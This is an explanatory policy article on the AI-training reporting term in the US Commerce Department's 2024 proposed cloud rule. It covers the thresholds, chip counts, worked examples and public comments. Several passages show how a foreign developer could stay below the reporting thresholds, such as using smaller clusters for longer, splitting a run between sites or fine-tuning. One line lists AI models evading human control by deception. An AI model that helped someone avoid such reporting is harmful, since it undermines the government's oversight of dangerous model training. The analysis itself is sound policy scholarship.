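# Large AI models that could aid "malicious cyber-enabled activity": a defined term in the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposed cloud rule

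## The proposed rule and the reports it would have required

On 29 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule for companies that rent out computing power. US cloud providers would have had to tell the department whenever a foreign customer used their machines to train any "large AI model with potential capabilities that could be used in" hacking or other "malicious cyber-enabled activity" (the "defined term" from here on). The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have added sections 7.300 to 7.310 to title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covering both identity checks on foreign customers and reports on AI training. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports in January 2025.

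A proposed rule has no legal force. A US agency normally publishes a draft, takes written comments from the public, and may then issue a binding final rule, revise the draft or drop it. BIS took comments until 29 April 2024. Until it completed the rulemaking, the requirements were "not yet effective", as the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

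### Rented servers and foreign attackers

Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) is rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run the operating systems and applications they choose, while the provider maintains the hardware. Customers may rent a whole physical machine or part of one, and free trials also count. The Department of Commerce interpreted the category broadly enough to include content delivery networks and proxy services. It excluded domain name registration, which gives the customer no computing resources.

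Cloud servers appeal to attackers because a hacker can open an account, use it to steal data, and move to a new server before investigators obtain the records for the first one. Tracing is even harder when the account belongs to a foreign reseller, a foreign person who holds an account with a US IaaS provider, resells the service, and may keep no record of the customers. Providers' own records also varied. When the department asked in 2021 what they collected from new customers, commenters described no common practice beyond collecting an email address and a means of payment. Robert O'Brien (2021), then national security adviser, called the situation a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

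AI training raised a somewhat different worry, that foreign attackers would rent large clusters to build models that assist or automate their attacks. In the older cases, the attacker uses the rented server to carry out the attack, so shutting it down ends at least that attack. But a trained model is a file that its owner can copy off the rented machines and run anywhere, so the training run is a good time for the government to find out who the owner is.

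Officials also had China's access to computer chips in mind. *US to propose 'know your customer' requirements for cloud providers* (iTnews Asia) reports an interview in which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named China and pointed out that American cloud data centres also contain chips under US export controls. A company that cannot buy such chips may still be able to rent them. Rozen and Hawkins (2024), in Bloomberg, described the proposal as an escalation of the technology conflict with Beijing. The draft, however, did not single out any country. It defined a "foreign person" as anyone other than a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, an entity organised under US law or a person located in the United States, so the term covered laboratories in Paris and Toronto as well as Shanghai.

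### Two executive orders

The proposed rule's legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president regulate foreign transactions in a declared emergency. President Barack Obama declared such an emergency over cyber attacks from abroad in *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2015). President Trump extended it for another year in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

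Two later orders built on that declaration. The first, Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021), gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations requiring US IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders. The proposed rule takes its title from this order. Trump signed the order on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The department missed the deadline. That September it asked the public how to write the regulations and received 21 comments, then published no draft for more than two years.

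President Joe Biden then signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(c) gave the Secretary 90 days to propose rules requiring US providers to report foreign training runs and to refuse service to foreign resellers that would not report theirs. Section 4.2(d) gave the Secretary 180 days to propose rules requiring foreign resellers to check their customers' identities. The order also required domestic developers of the largest models to report on themselves, under a different statute. Biden presumably made US providers report foreign training runs because a foreign developer may be beyond the reach of US law, while the American company that rents it servers is not.

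The 90-day deadline fell on Sunday, 28 January 2024. BIS had filed its proposed rule the Friday before, combining the instructions from both orders in one document. Neither president set a deadline for a final rule.

### Customer identification

Every US IaaS provider would have needed a customer identification program, meaning written procedures for collecting customers' details and verifying the identity of foreign customers. Those details included name, address, means of payment, email, telephone number and the IP (internet protocol) addresses from which the customer used the account. Providers would also have had to identify companies' beneficial owners (people with substantial control or at least a 25% stake) and keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used. They would have had to certify the program to the department every year and hold their foreign resellers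 to the same standard. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), a press release, compared these requirements to the "know your customer" checks used in other industries. The training reports depended on these programs because a provider needs to know which customers are foreign to know which training runs to report. The certification form would also have required providers to describe their tools for detecting such runs.

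### The duty to report, step by step

Section 7.308 would have required the US IaaS provider, not the model's developer, to file a report when the provider had knowledge of a covered transaction. US resellers counted as providers, but foreign subsidiaries of US providers did not.

A covered transaction was one that a foreign person carries out, or that someone else carries out for a foreign person, and that results or could result in the training of a model that meets the defined term. The Department of Commerce defined "transaction" broadly, as any transfer of value, proposed or completed, and "training" just as broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. The defined term would narrow the rule through technical conditions (measurable criteria such as the amount of computation in training) that the Secretary would publish separately. Raimondo described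 the rule more loosely, speaking of hearing "every time a non-U.S. entity" trains a large language model on an American cloud, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*.

BIS took its definition of "knowledge" from its export regulations. The definition covers actual knowledge and awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of facts. A provider with thousands of AI chips running for months under one foreign account would have had difficulty defending itself by saying it never asked what the chips were for.

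The report was due within 15 calendar days, but the draft was inconsistent about when that period began. One paragraph tied the duty to the provider's knowledge of the transaction. Another started the period at the transaction "occurring" or at knowledge of it, so on a literal reading the deadline could pass before the provider knew of the transaction. A foreign reseller had 15 days to report to its US provider, and the provider had to pass the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines could also conflict. A reseller that first learned of a training run on day 20 could report on time on day 35, five days after its provider's deadline.

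Providers would also have had 15 days to answer any request from BIS for more information, and 15 days to correct a report after learning of a mistake.

As for contents, Biden's order set a minimum of two facts, the identity of the foreign person and the existence of the training run. The draft regulation went a good deal further. On the customer, it called for:

- legal and business names, addresses, the ultimate beneficial owner, and the place from which the training request came;
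- the means and source of payment, down to card numbers or cryptocurrency wallets;
- email, telephone, and the IP addresses behind the account, with the date and time of each access.

On the training run, it called for:

- an estimate of the number of operations, where an operation is one integer or floating-point calculation;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the model of AI chip;
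- the policies for storing and protecting the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model);
- any security incident in the last four years that had led to unauthorised access to weights or source code, or to other major damage.

A cloud provider knows which chips it rents out and for how long, but it would mostly have had to ask customers how they guard their weights and whether someone broke in three years ago. The list of required information does not cover what the model is for or how well it performs at hacking. An initial report would therefore have shown the department who was training a large model, but the department would have needed a follow-up request to find out whether the model was dangerous.

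### The four worked examples

In the rule's first example, Corporation A, a foreign company, signs an agreement to train a model on the infrastructure of Corporation B, a US provider. The transaction is covered because the specifications meet the technical conditions. Since the rule would also have covered proposed transactions, B would have had to report this one without waiting for the training to start.

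In the second example, a US company invests in a foreign one and pays part of the investment in credits for its own computing infrastructure. If the US company has reason to believe that the foreign company plans to use the credits to train a model that meets the term's definition, the investment is a covered transaction. Without this example, an investor might have argued that it had only bought shares and had not rented computing infrastructure to anyone.

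The third example concerns a model that comes to qualify during training. A US company agrees to train a model for a foreign client, and the initial specifications fall short of the technical conditions. After training begins, a change in the procedure or a new insight into what the model can do gives the company reason to believe that the model will meet them, and the transaction becomes covered. The provider's judgement at signing is therefore not final. The company in this example is doing the training itself and can watch the model improve, but one that only rents out the machines may see little more than how heavily they are used.

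In the last example, a US company trains a model for a foreign client on computers housed in a third company's building. The US company must report, but the building's owner need not.

The third and fourth examples do not clearly fit the duty they illustrate. Section 7.308 applies to US IaaS providers, but these examples describe the reporting company only as "a U.S. person" that trains models for clients. The Department of Commerce did not explain whether such a firm counts as an IaaS provider. None of the four examples involves a foreign reseller, although much of the section concerns resellers.

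### Exemptions, enforcement and cost

A provider with good security practices could have applied for an exemption from customer identification. It would have needed an approved program for detecting and stopping abuse of its services, and the Secretary of Commerce would have considered its cooperation with law enforcement, among other things. The exemption would not have covered the training reports, so even an exempt provider would have had to determine which of its large customers were foreign.

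A provider with evidence that a foreign reseller was not reporting would have had to notify the reseller and ask for written proof that it was complying or had corrected the failure. If the reseller still did not comply, the provider would have had to suspend service until the reseller gave adequate assurances of future compliance.

IEEPA set the penalties. A civil penalty could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a large training run, the transaction value would determine the maximum, so a $50 million contract could lead to a $100 million penalty. Wilful violations carried a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

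BIS estimated that the whole rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 entities. The lower figure covers a core group of US IaaS providers. The upper figure adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in a 2020 Census Bureau count, though the Department of Commerce acknowledged that most of them probably do not resell IaaS. Because of that uncertainty, the estimated cost ranges from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. Most of it is for carrying out and updating the customer identification programs, which account for about 65% of the low estimate and 84% of the high one. Handling reports, both from foreign resellers and on training runs, accounts for roughly 9% of each estimate.

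The department estimated that a single training report would take about 20 minutes on average. That seems plausible for filling in a form with the facts already at hand, but much less so for finding out about a customer's past security breaches. The department gave no dollar figure for the rule's benefits because it lacked the data to put a value on the attacks the rule might prevent.

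## What the definition says and which models it covers

The definition, in section 7.301 of the proposed rule, has two sentences. One describes the models by their technical features and by what a hacker could do with them. The other covers any model that meets technical conditions BIS would publish later in interpretive rules (agency statements of what an existing rule means). BIS published none of these conditions with the draft. The draft gives no figure for training compute, and the closest the relevant definitions come to a number is "tens of billions of parameters".

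### The description

To fit the definition, a model must have either the "technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model" or "technical parameters of concern", and it must also have certain capabilities. The Department of Commerce did not define "technical parameters of concern" or give an example.

The capabilities are those that someone could use to "aid or automate aspects of" malicious cyber-enabled activity. The department gave seven examples and left the list open:

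- social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or access;
- discovering vulnerabilities in software;
- denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until its users cannot reach it;
- data poisoning, which corrupts the data a system relies on or learns from;
- selecting targets and ranking them;
- generating or spreading disinformation or misinformation;
- remote command and control, such as sending instructions to machines that the attacker has already broken into.

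Almost any capable language model meets this description. The department did not require a model to do any of these things well, or better than the tools hackers already had. A model that only forecasts the weather would presumably fall outside the description, but a customer-service chatbot that writes fluent emails could aid social engineering. The definition therefore has to rely mostly on its technical features to limit which models it covers.

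The department copied the term "dual-use foundation model" from Biden's order. It means a model that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting missing pieces of the data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. Examples include helping non-experts make chemical or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading human control by deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse.

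It is hard to tell which parts of this the department meant by "technical conditions". In its ordinary sense, the phrase covers a parameter count but not skill at making weapons, which is a capability. The order, published in the Federal Register, uses the phrase more narrowly. Section 4.2(b), on domestic reporting, required the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for models and computing clusters. Until those were defined, the reporting requirements applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data.

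These readings give very different results. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train. It has "tens of billions of parameters", but its training compute is about a sixteenth of 10^26 operations.

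### Malicious activity and disinformation

The definition of "malicious cyber-enabled activities" comes from Trump's 2021 order and covers activities that "seek to compromise or impair the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of computer systems, networks, computer-controlled infrastructure, or the information stored on them. Stealing a customer database breaches confidentiality, altering its records breaches integrity, and taking it offline breaches availability.

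The definition of malicious cyber-enabled activity excludes activity that US law authorises or that complies with it, so a security tester who breaks into a client's network with permission is not acting maliciously. This exclusion would have done little to help the developer of a security-testing model, because the model's coverage depends on what someone *could* do with it, and a tool that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

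Disinformation is on the department's list but fits this definition badly. If a foreign agency uses a model to write ten thousand false posts about an election and publishes them from its own accounts, nobody has broken into anything, and the social network is still working as designed. The best argument for including the posts is that the department defined integrity to include the "authenticity" of information, which might cover a forged government statement or an account that impersonates a real person. Even then, the definition would not cover an ordinary lie that someone posts under their own name.

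The list makes more sense if disinformation counts only when it forms part of an attack on a computer system, such as a fake news story that lures readers to a page carrying malware. Under this narrower reading, the item adds little to social engineering. The choice of reading would rarely have affected whether a provider had to report, since a model that can write propaganda can usually write a phishing email too.

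### Before BIS published any conditions

Suppose BIS had made the rule final without publishing technical conditions. Would the description have applied by itself?

The wording of the proposed rule suggests that a model could qualify without meeting the published conditions. The department wrote that a model qualifies "if" it meets them, not "only if" it does. The worked example of a model that comes to qualify during training also supports this reading, because new insights into the model's capabilities can make the transaction reportable. That would be odd if only published figures counted.

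The preamble, the department's explanation of its draft, suggests the opposite. It refers to the technical conditions "necessary for a large AI model to meet the definition" and calls the Secretary's determination a "binding interpretation" of the term. If the conditions are necessary, a model cannot qualify before they exist. The preamble's version of the definition also lacks the sentence on interpretive rules and has a stray "as necessary and appropriate" in the middle of the item on command and control, apparently left over from the order's instruction to update the conditions.

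Another possible threshold is the default in the order itself, which was for use until the Secretary set conditions. The proposed rule does not mention this default. But the department asked for comments on warning signs that a customer was training a model with "the technical conditions set out in E.O. 14110", so officials evidently had the order's figures in mind.

The default threshold is the most workable of these answers because a provider can estimate operations and count machines, but cannot look up a "parameter of concern". Under the text, BIS could still argue that a model below the threshold fitted the description, and the penalties gave providers a reason to report doubtful cases.

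### The default threshold

Under section 4.2(c)(iii), a model counts as having potential capabilities for malicious cyber activity if it meets both a compute test and a cluster test:

- **Compute:** the model requires more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- **Cluster:** the model trains on a computing cluster with a set of machines in a single datacenter, connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

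The machines must be "transitively connected", meaning each can reach every other, directly or through other machines. The order gives the capacity as "10^20" without "at least", but the only sensible reading includes clusters with more capacity.

Because "and" joins the two tests, a foreign customer's model must pass both to count. Section 4.2(b) uses the same figures for domestic reporting but applies them separately, so a developer reports a model that passes 10^26 operations wherever it was trained, and the owner of a large enough cluster reports the cluster even if it has trained nothing. Section 4.2(c) also lacks the lower figure for biological models, which makes sense in a provision about hacking.

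The cluster test doesn't account for how long a training run lasts or how much of the cluster's capacity it uses. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second needs 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the compute figure. No cluster works at its theoretical maximum for a whole training run, because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% of the maximum, the run takes about 29 days.

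A cluster half that size, with a capacity of 5 × 10^19 operations per second, performs 2 × 10^19 per second at 40% use and passes 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The resulting model could be identical to the one from the larger cluster, but it would not meet the default threshold however long the run continued. A developer could therefore stay below the threshold by using the smaller cluster and training for an extra month.

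### Counting chips

Nvidia's specification for the H100, a widely used AI chip of the period, gives the SXM version a maximum of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. This means the chip uses 16 binary digits for each number, and fewer digits would make the arithmetic faster but less exact. At the maximum speed, a capacity of 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 chips.

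At 8-bit precision, the same chip reaches about 1,979 trillion operations per second, so about 50,500 chips are enough. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for calculations that skip certain zeros, a technique known as sparsity. At that speed, about 25,300 chips would meet the test.

The order does not specify a precision and counts any mathematical operation on integers or floating-point numbers, whether they have 8 bits or 64. The half-sized cluster in the example above, with about 50,500 H100s, falls well short of the threshold at 16-bit precision but just about meets it at 8-bit. The phrase "theoretical maximum" arguably favours using the speed of the fastest format the chip supports, even if the customer trains at 16-bit precision. BIS's export controls on chips largely avoid this problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, so halving the precision and doubling the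 speed leaves the score unchanged.

Precision has less effect on the compute test, because training a given model on given data takes roughly the same number of operations at 8 bits as at 16, although it is faster at 8. The definition of an operation also includes any "assignment" involving floating-point numbers. In ordinary programming, storing a value in memory is an assignment, but engineers do not normally count it when they estimate training compute.

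### Hard cases

A foreign company could split one training run between 50,500 H100s in Virginia and another 50,500 in Ohio. Using the 16-bit figure, the two sites together have a capacity of about 10^20 operations per second and could pass 10^26 operations in roughly a month, if the connection between them did not slow the work. Neither site is large enough alone, so the model does not meet the default threshold. It would meet the model test in section 4.2(b), which does not depend on location. If one site had 101,000 chips by itself, the model would probably meet the default threshold too, because the cluster would then include enough machines in one place.

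Neither the order nor the proposed rule defines "datacenter", so it is unclear whether several buildings on one campus count as one datacenter. The order also does not specify how to treat a customer who rents half of a 101,000-chip cluster for a two-month run. That run meets the threshold if the cluster includes everything the provider has wired together, but not if it includes only the rented machines.

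**A small model built for hacking.** Suppose someone builds a model with 3 billion parameters for hacking, the purpose the rule was about, and trains it on a trillion tokens of computer code and records of past attacks. Training would take about 1.8 × 10^22 operations, less than a five-thousandth of the compute figure. The model would not be a dual-use foundation model either, because it is too small and its training data is too narrow.

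The definition might cover a small model trained on attack code, but only through the phrase "technical parameters of concern". Although the defined term begins with "large", the definition sets no minimum size for models with such parameters. The Secretary could perhaps have published conditions that covered these small models. Until the Secretary did so, a provider would have had little basis for recognising one, because a training run of that size looks much like thousands of harmless ones.

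Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, usually on a narrower task. Suppose a foreign customer rents eight H100s and spends ten hours fine-tuning a published model to write attack code. The model originally took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, the fine-tuning takes about 10^20 operations, around a millionth of the threshold.

Fine-tuning falls within the proposed rule's broad definition of "training", but whether the run is reportable depends on which operations count. The default threshold is based on the computing power the *model* requires, which suggests adding the original training to the fine-tuning. The model would then pass the compute test, and the result of the cluster test would depend on whether "trained on" refers to the original cluster or the eight rented chips. But the proposed report would have to state the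 operations used in the *training run*, which suggests counting only the operations from the ten hours of fine-tuning.

In the preamble, the department also mentioned the compute used to "pre-train" a model as an example of a technical condition. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. A condition based on pre-training compute would cover the fine-tuned model because the original model's pre-training would count. It would not count reinforcement learning or other later training, however much compute the developer used for it.

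The department did not address the consequences of counting every fine-tuning run on a very large model or of counting none. If every run counted, providers would have had to report many small jobs by ordinary businesses, but if none did, a customer could turn a published model into a hacking tool without anyone filing a report.

**A general chatbot that can write phishing emails.** The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation can write a convincing fake message from a bank, so it has a capability on the department's list. It also meets the data and parameter requirements for a dual-use foundation model, since it was trained on broad data and is large enough. But it must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk, or be easy to modify so that it does. Whether writing phishing emails meets that standard is debatable, but the model falls below the default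 threshold either way because it used too little compute.

A chatbot that meets both tests counts whether or not it can write such an email, because the order uses computing power as a substitute for testing what the model can do. Its developer could not exempt it by showing that it refuses every harmful request. A weather model that meets both tests also counts under the order, even though it would fall outside the proposed rule's description.

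### Frontier models below 10^26

Compute can substitute for capability only if the most capable models also take the most computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

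The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quoted a further remark from Anthropic's release that "in many cases they used considerably less". The same post reported a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of the models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more than 10^26.

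Anthropic is an American company, so the proposed rule would not have required reports on its training runs. But a foreign developer with similar methods could train a comparable model on rented American machines and stay under the default threshold without trying to. The threshold of 10^26 operations dates from October 2023, and better algorithms have since let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations.

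Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a lower regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. McCandlish also argued that regulators should consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run.

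To fix the default threshold, the Secretary would have had to lower the compute figure and either lower the cluster figure too or drop the cluster test and count models by training compute alone, as section 4.2(b) does. About 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization can perform 10^25 operations in 29 days, but their 16-bit capacity is only a tenth of what the cluster test requires, so lowering the compute figure alone would not have brought such a run within the rule.

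## What commenters said

BIS received 522 comments on the proposed rule, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Much of the argument was about identity checks on ordinary cloud customers, but trade associations, researchers and a civil liberties group also addressed the defined term and the training reports. Even commenters who supported reporting in principle wanted changes to the draft.

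### The case for reporting

BIS wanted to monitor foreign efforts to build models that could assist or automate cyber attacks, and cloud providers are well placed to notice such efforts. Part of the industry accepted this reasoning. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, wrote that know-your-customer requirements could "play an important role" in overseeing AI if they focused on the most capable models.

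Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also supported identity checks. Their *CSET IaaS KYC RFI Response* called the checks an important first step against both hackers who rent servers and developers who train dangerous models. In a separate rulemaking on export controls, CSET's *comment on advanced computing chips rule* had said that Chinese customers may hide their identity or location when they use chips through the cloud. Controls on that access depend heavily on how well providers check their customers. The Center for AI Policy, an AI safety group, said in its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) that it wanted to help BIS shape the rules effectively.

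The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, data centres and domain registrars, opposed identity checks. It relied heavily on a September 2023 finding by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) that such checks "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign attackers' abuse of American infrastructure. NSTAC expected the market in stolen and false identities to grow to meet attackers' demand. The Record reported that NSTAC also thought the checks could benefit Chinese cloud providers.

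NSTAC's finding was about customer identification under Trump's 2021 order. Biden ordered the AI reports a month after the committee finished, and its reasoning applies only partly to them. A hacker needs a cheap server for a few hours and can get one with a stolen card. A customer who wants tens of thousands of AI chips for a month has to negotiate a contract and pay tens of millions of dollars, and a stolen identity would probably be discovered along the way. A front company with genuine papers is the greater worry. The US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2024) warned that malicious actors are "entirely capable" of giving valid company and end-use information.

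### What the training reports were for

Feldgoise and Dohmen thought BIS had clearly explained the threat behind identity checks but had not explained the one behind training reports. They asked why BIS would monitor a model's training and not its deployment, when the harm depends largely on how people use the model. An attacker may not need to train a model at all. Criminals had recently used Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They suggested that BIS might do better to look for dangerous models running on cloud platforms, if that was technically feasible. They also wanted BIS to state any concerns it had about foreign AI beyond cyber attacks. Raimondo's remarks about China suggest that it had such concerns.

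In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the think tank ITIF complained more broadly that the administration had given no clear body of evidence that the proposal was necessary or would work.

The CSET criticism holds for any attacker who relies on a ready-made model. Someone who downloads an open model, or buys resold access to a commercial one, does no training that a provider could report. At most, the reports would have identified an open model's developer, and only if the developer was foreign and had rented American machines.

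Monitoring deployment also has a gap, because an attacker can download an open model and run it on hardware at home. The government could have learned about a model from training reports before its developer released it. The reports could also have covered a hacking model that a foreign intelligence service trained on rented machines and never released.

Feldgoise and Dohmen advised BIS to proceed with identity checks but delay the AI reports until allies had adopted matching rules. Allied governments might object to Washington collecting information about their developers' models. Developers, honest or not, could also move to foreign cloud providers, which the two executive orders did not cover. Amazon Web Services raised the same concern about the rule as a whole (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal to address malicious*). A high threshold would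 have weakened this objection, because a customer who needs 100,000 chips in one place has few alternatives, while one who needs eight can move easily.

Other commenters proposed quicker ways to address the problem with allies. The *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), signed by eleven associations including the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), asked BIS to consider limiting the reports to "countries of concern". That would have immediately exempted laboratories in allied countries such as France and Canada. But a developer in a listed country could have rented machines through a company elsewhere, and BIS would then have had to prove whom the company was acting for. BSA wanted developers to report to their own governments, which would share the information with one another. This might work between the United States and France, but it would do little about Chinese developers,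 because the Chinese government has no obvious reason to take part.

The associations also asked BIS to split the rule in two and take more time over the AI half. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA 2024) pointed out that government and industry had studied identity checks for years, while the thinking on training reports was much less developed. Feldgoise and Dohmen of CSET gave similar advice, but they wanted identity checks first, whereas the associations doubted that the checks would work and preferred programs for detecting abuse.

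### A definition that covers almost everything

Commenters said the definition covered nearly all ordinary models. In Feldgoise and Dohmen's reading, any model that can write computer code has the capabilities BIS described, and most of the latest language models could already do so. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued in *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) that the definition also covers models that can produce text and images but not code, because the list of capabilities includes social engineering and disinformation. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought that a model that generates phone numbers to dial might also qualify.

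SIIA called the definition "vague and overbroad" and made similar objections to related terms. A covered transaction is one that results or "could result" in training, and almost any purchase of computing power could eventually lead to training. SIIA wanted BIS to delete "could result" and to exclude fine-tuning. In BIS's first worked example, the provider must report when the customer signs the agreement, before any training has happened. Without "could result", only transactions that actually result in a model would count, and the government might not hear of a training run until it was over. A phrase such as "is intended to result" would have addressed most of SIIA's concern and kept the early warning.

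BIS's only answer in the draft, if it is one, was that technical conditions would narrow the definition later. That works only if a model must meet the conditions, and the draft was unclear on whether it must. The ambiguity shows in SIIA's comment, which quoted the definition with an added "[if]" joining its two sentences. The addition makes the conditions a requirement for every model. On that reading, narrow conditions would have removed most of the breadth that SIIA complained about.

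Several commenters wanted a compute figure in the rule, and BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce both suggested 10^26 operations. Voci (2024), writing for the Chamber, also proposed requiring that the chips fall under export classification 3A090.a, which includes the H100, and that the customer use the computing power within a limited period, such as three months. Without the time limit, a customer could exceed the figure through years of work unrelated to training.

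The Chamber wanted a narrower rule, but its test would have covered smaller clusters than the default threshold. About 32,500 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak would perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, while the default threshold requires a cluster about three times that size. A customer could also avoid being reported under the Chamber's test by using fewer chips for longer, since 25,000 chips would need about 117 days, which exceeds the time limit.

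The Consumer Technology Association (2024) called compute a rough approximation of a model's capabilities and "not a strong indicator of risk", but conceded that nothing better existed. Its evidence was poor, because it cited a glossary entry about operations *per second*, which measures how fast hardware runs, not how much computation went into a model. BSA made the better criticism that a compute threshold misses powerful small models and also catches heavy computing unrelated to AI, because providers cannot tell that computing from AI work.

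Feldgoise and Dohmen still considered a compute threshold the best option, provided BIS kept revising it. A threshold set too low would give officials more models than they could review, while one set too high would miss dangerous models. A developer might also split a training run among several providers so that none of them saw the total compute. BSA objected that providers would have no predictable benchmark if BIS could change the conditions. Both points are fair, but the researchers' advice has held up better. A threshold fixed at the figure BSA and the Chamber suggested would now miss foreign models comparable to most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

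### What a provider can see

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that providers cannot monitor what customers run on their servers, so they cannot tell when someone is training a model. It added that even if they could, they probably lack staff who could judge whether the model met BIS's conditions.

The claim that providers cannot tell what their customers are doing is overstated for large training runs. SIIA, the Chamber and the Consumer Technology Association all acknowledged that a provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and on what kind of hardware. A customer using eight chips for ten hours could be doing almost anything, but one using tens of thousands of linked AI chips for months is probably either training a model or serving one to users, and the provider could ask which. BIS also did not demand constant surveillance, since the duty to report began with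 knowledge. The coalition worried that, because knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, a provider that never looked inside a customer's servers might still be penalized for not reporting something it should have guessed.

To remove that risk, the coalition proposed that providers ask customers to certify whether their models met the technical conditions. A provider that relied on the answer would count as having complied. In discussing identity checks, the coalition cited federal television captioning rules as a precedent. Those rules let a distributor rely on a programmer's certificate unless the distributor knows or should know that the certificate is false.

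The coalition's proposal for AI models leaves out that exception and is too lenient without it. A customer using 50,000 chips could certify that it was not training a large model, and the provider could file the certificate without asking anything more. With the exception, certificates seem a sensible way to handle borderline cases. They would not stop a careful liar, but a provider could at least compare each answer with the hardware in use.

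Commenters had a stronger case against the required contents of the reports. BIS wanted providers to report customers' training practices and past security breaches, information that providers generally do not have. BSA noted that contracts and some local laws limit providers' access to customers' data, and SIIA expected customers to refuse to share the information because they regard it as highly confidential.

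The Chamber proposed that providers report only the amount of computing power and the type of infrastructure that the customer used for training. Together with the customer's identity, that is close to the minimum of two facts that Biden's order required, so BIS could have accepted the proposal without a change to the order. BSA suggested that foreign customers report directly to the government and that providers only check that they had. A foreign company might ignore an American reporting duty, but that would be harder if its provider refused service until it reported.

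### The Stored Communications Act

The most common legal objection in these comments concerns the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law that the proposed rule does not mention. Salgado and Litt (2024) set out the objection in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, six days before the comment deadline. Richard Salgado is a former director of law enforcement and information security at Google, and Robert Litt is a former general counsel to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

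The Stored Communications Act of 1986 applies to companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, which is almost exactly how BIS defined IaaS. It forbids them to give the government customer records without a subpoena, court order or warrant, apart from narrow exceptions such as customer consent or a threat to life. The training reports would have contained names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and BIS planned to collect them without any of these legal orders. A regulation or executive order cannot override an act of Congress. IEEPA is also an act of Congress, but Salgado and Litt argued that its general wording from the 1970s does not displace a later, more specific law.

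BSA, SIIA, the Chamber and the Center for Democracy & Technology all raised the conflict. BSA added that some details of a training run might count as the content of communications, for which the government needs a warrant. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted BIS to drop section 7.308 or apply it only to providers outside the act.

Consent is the most promising way around the problem. A provider could refuse to rent large clusters to foreign customers unless they agreed to the report. The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote that the consent exception did not apply, which seems right for the draft because BIS had not made the reports depend on consent. A revised rule could have done so, though a court might doubt whether customers consent freely if the government makes agreement a condition of service. BSA's plan to have customers report on themselves avoids most of the difficulty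 because the provider discloses nothing.

### Notice and comment

BIS planned to set the technical conditions through interpretive rules, which the Administrative Procedure Act exempts from the usual public comment. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that these rules would not be interpretive.

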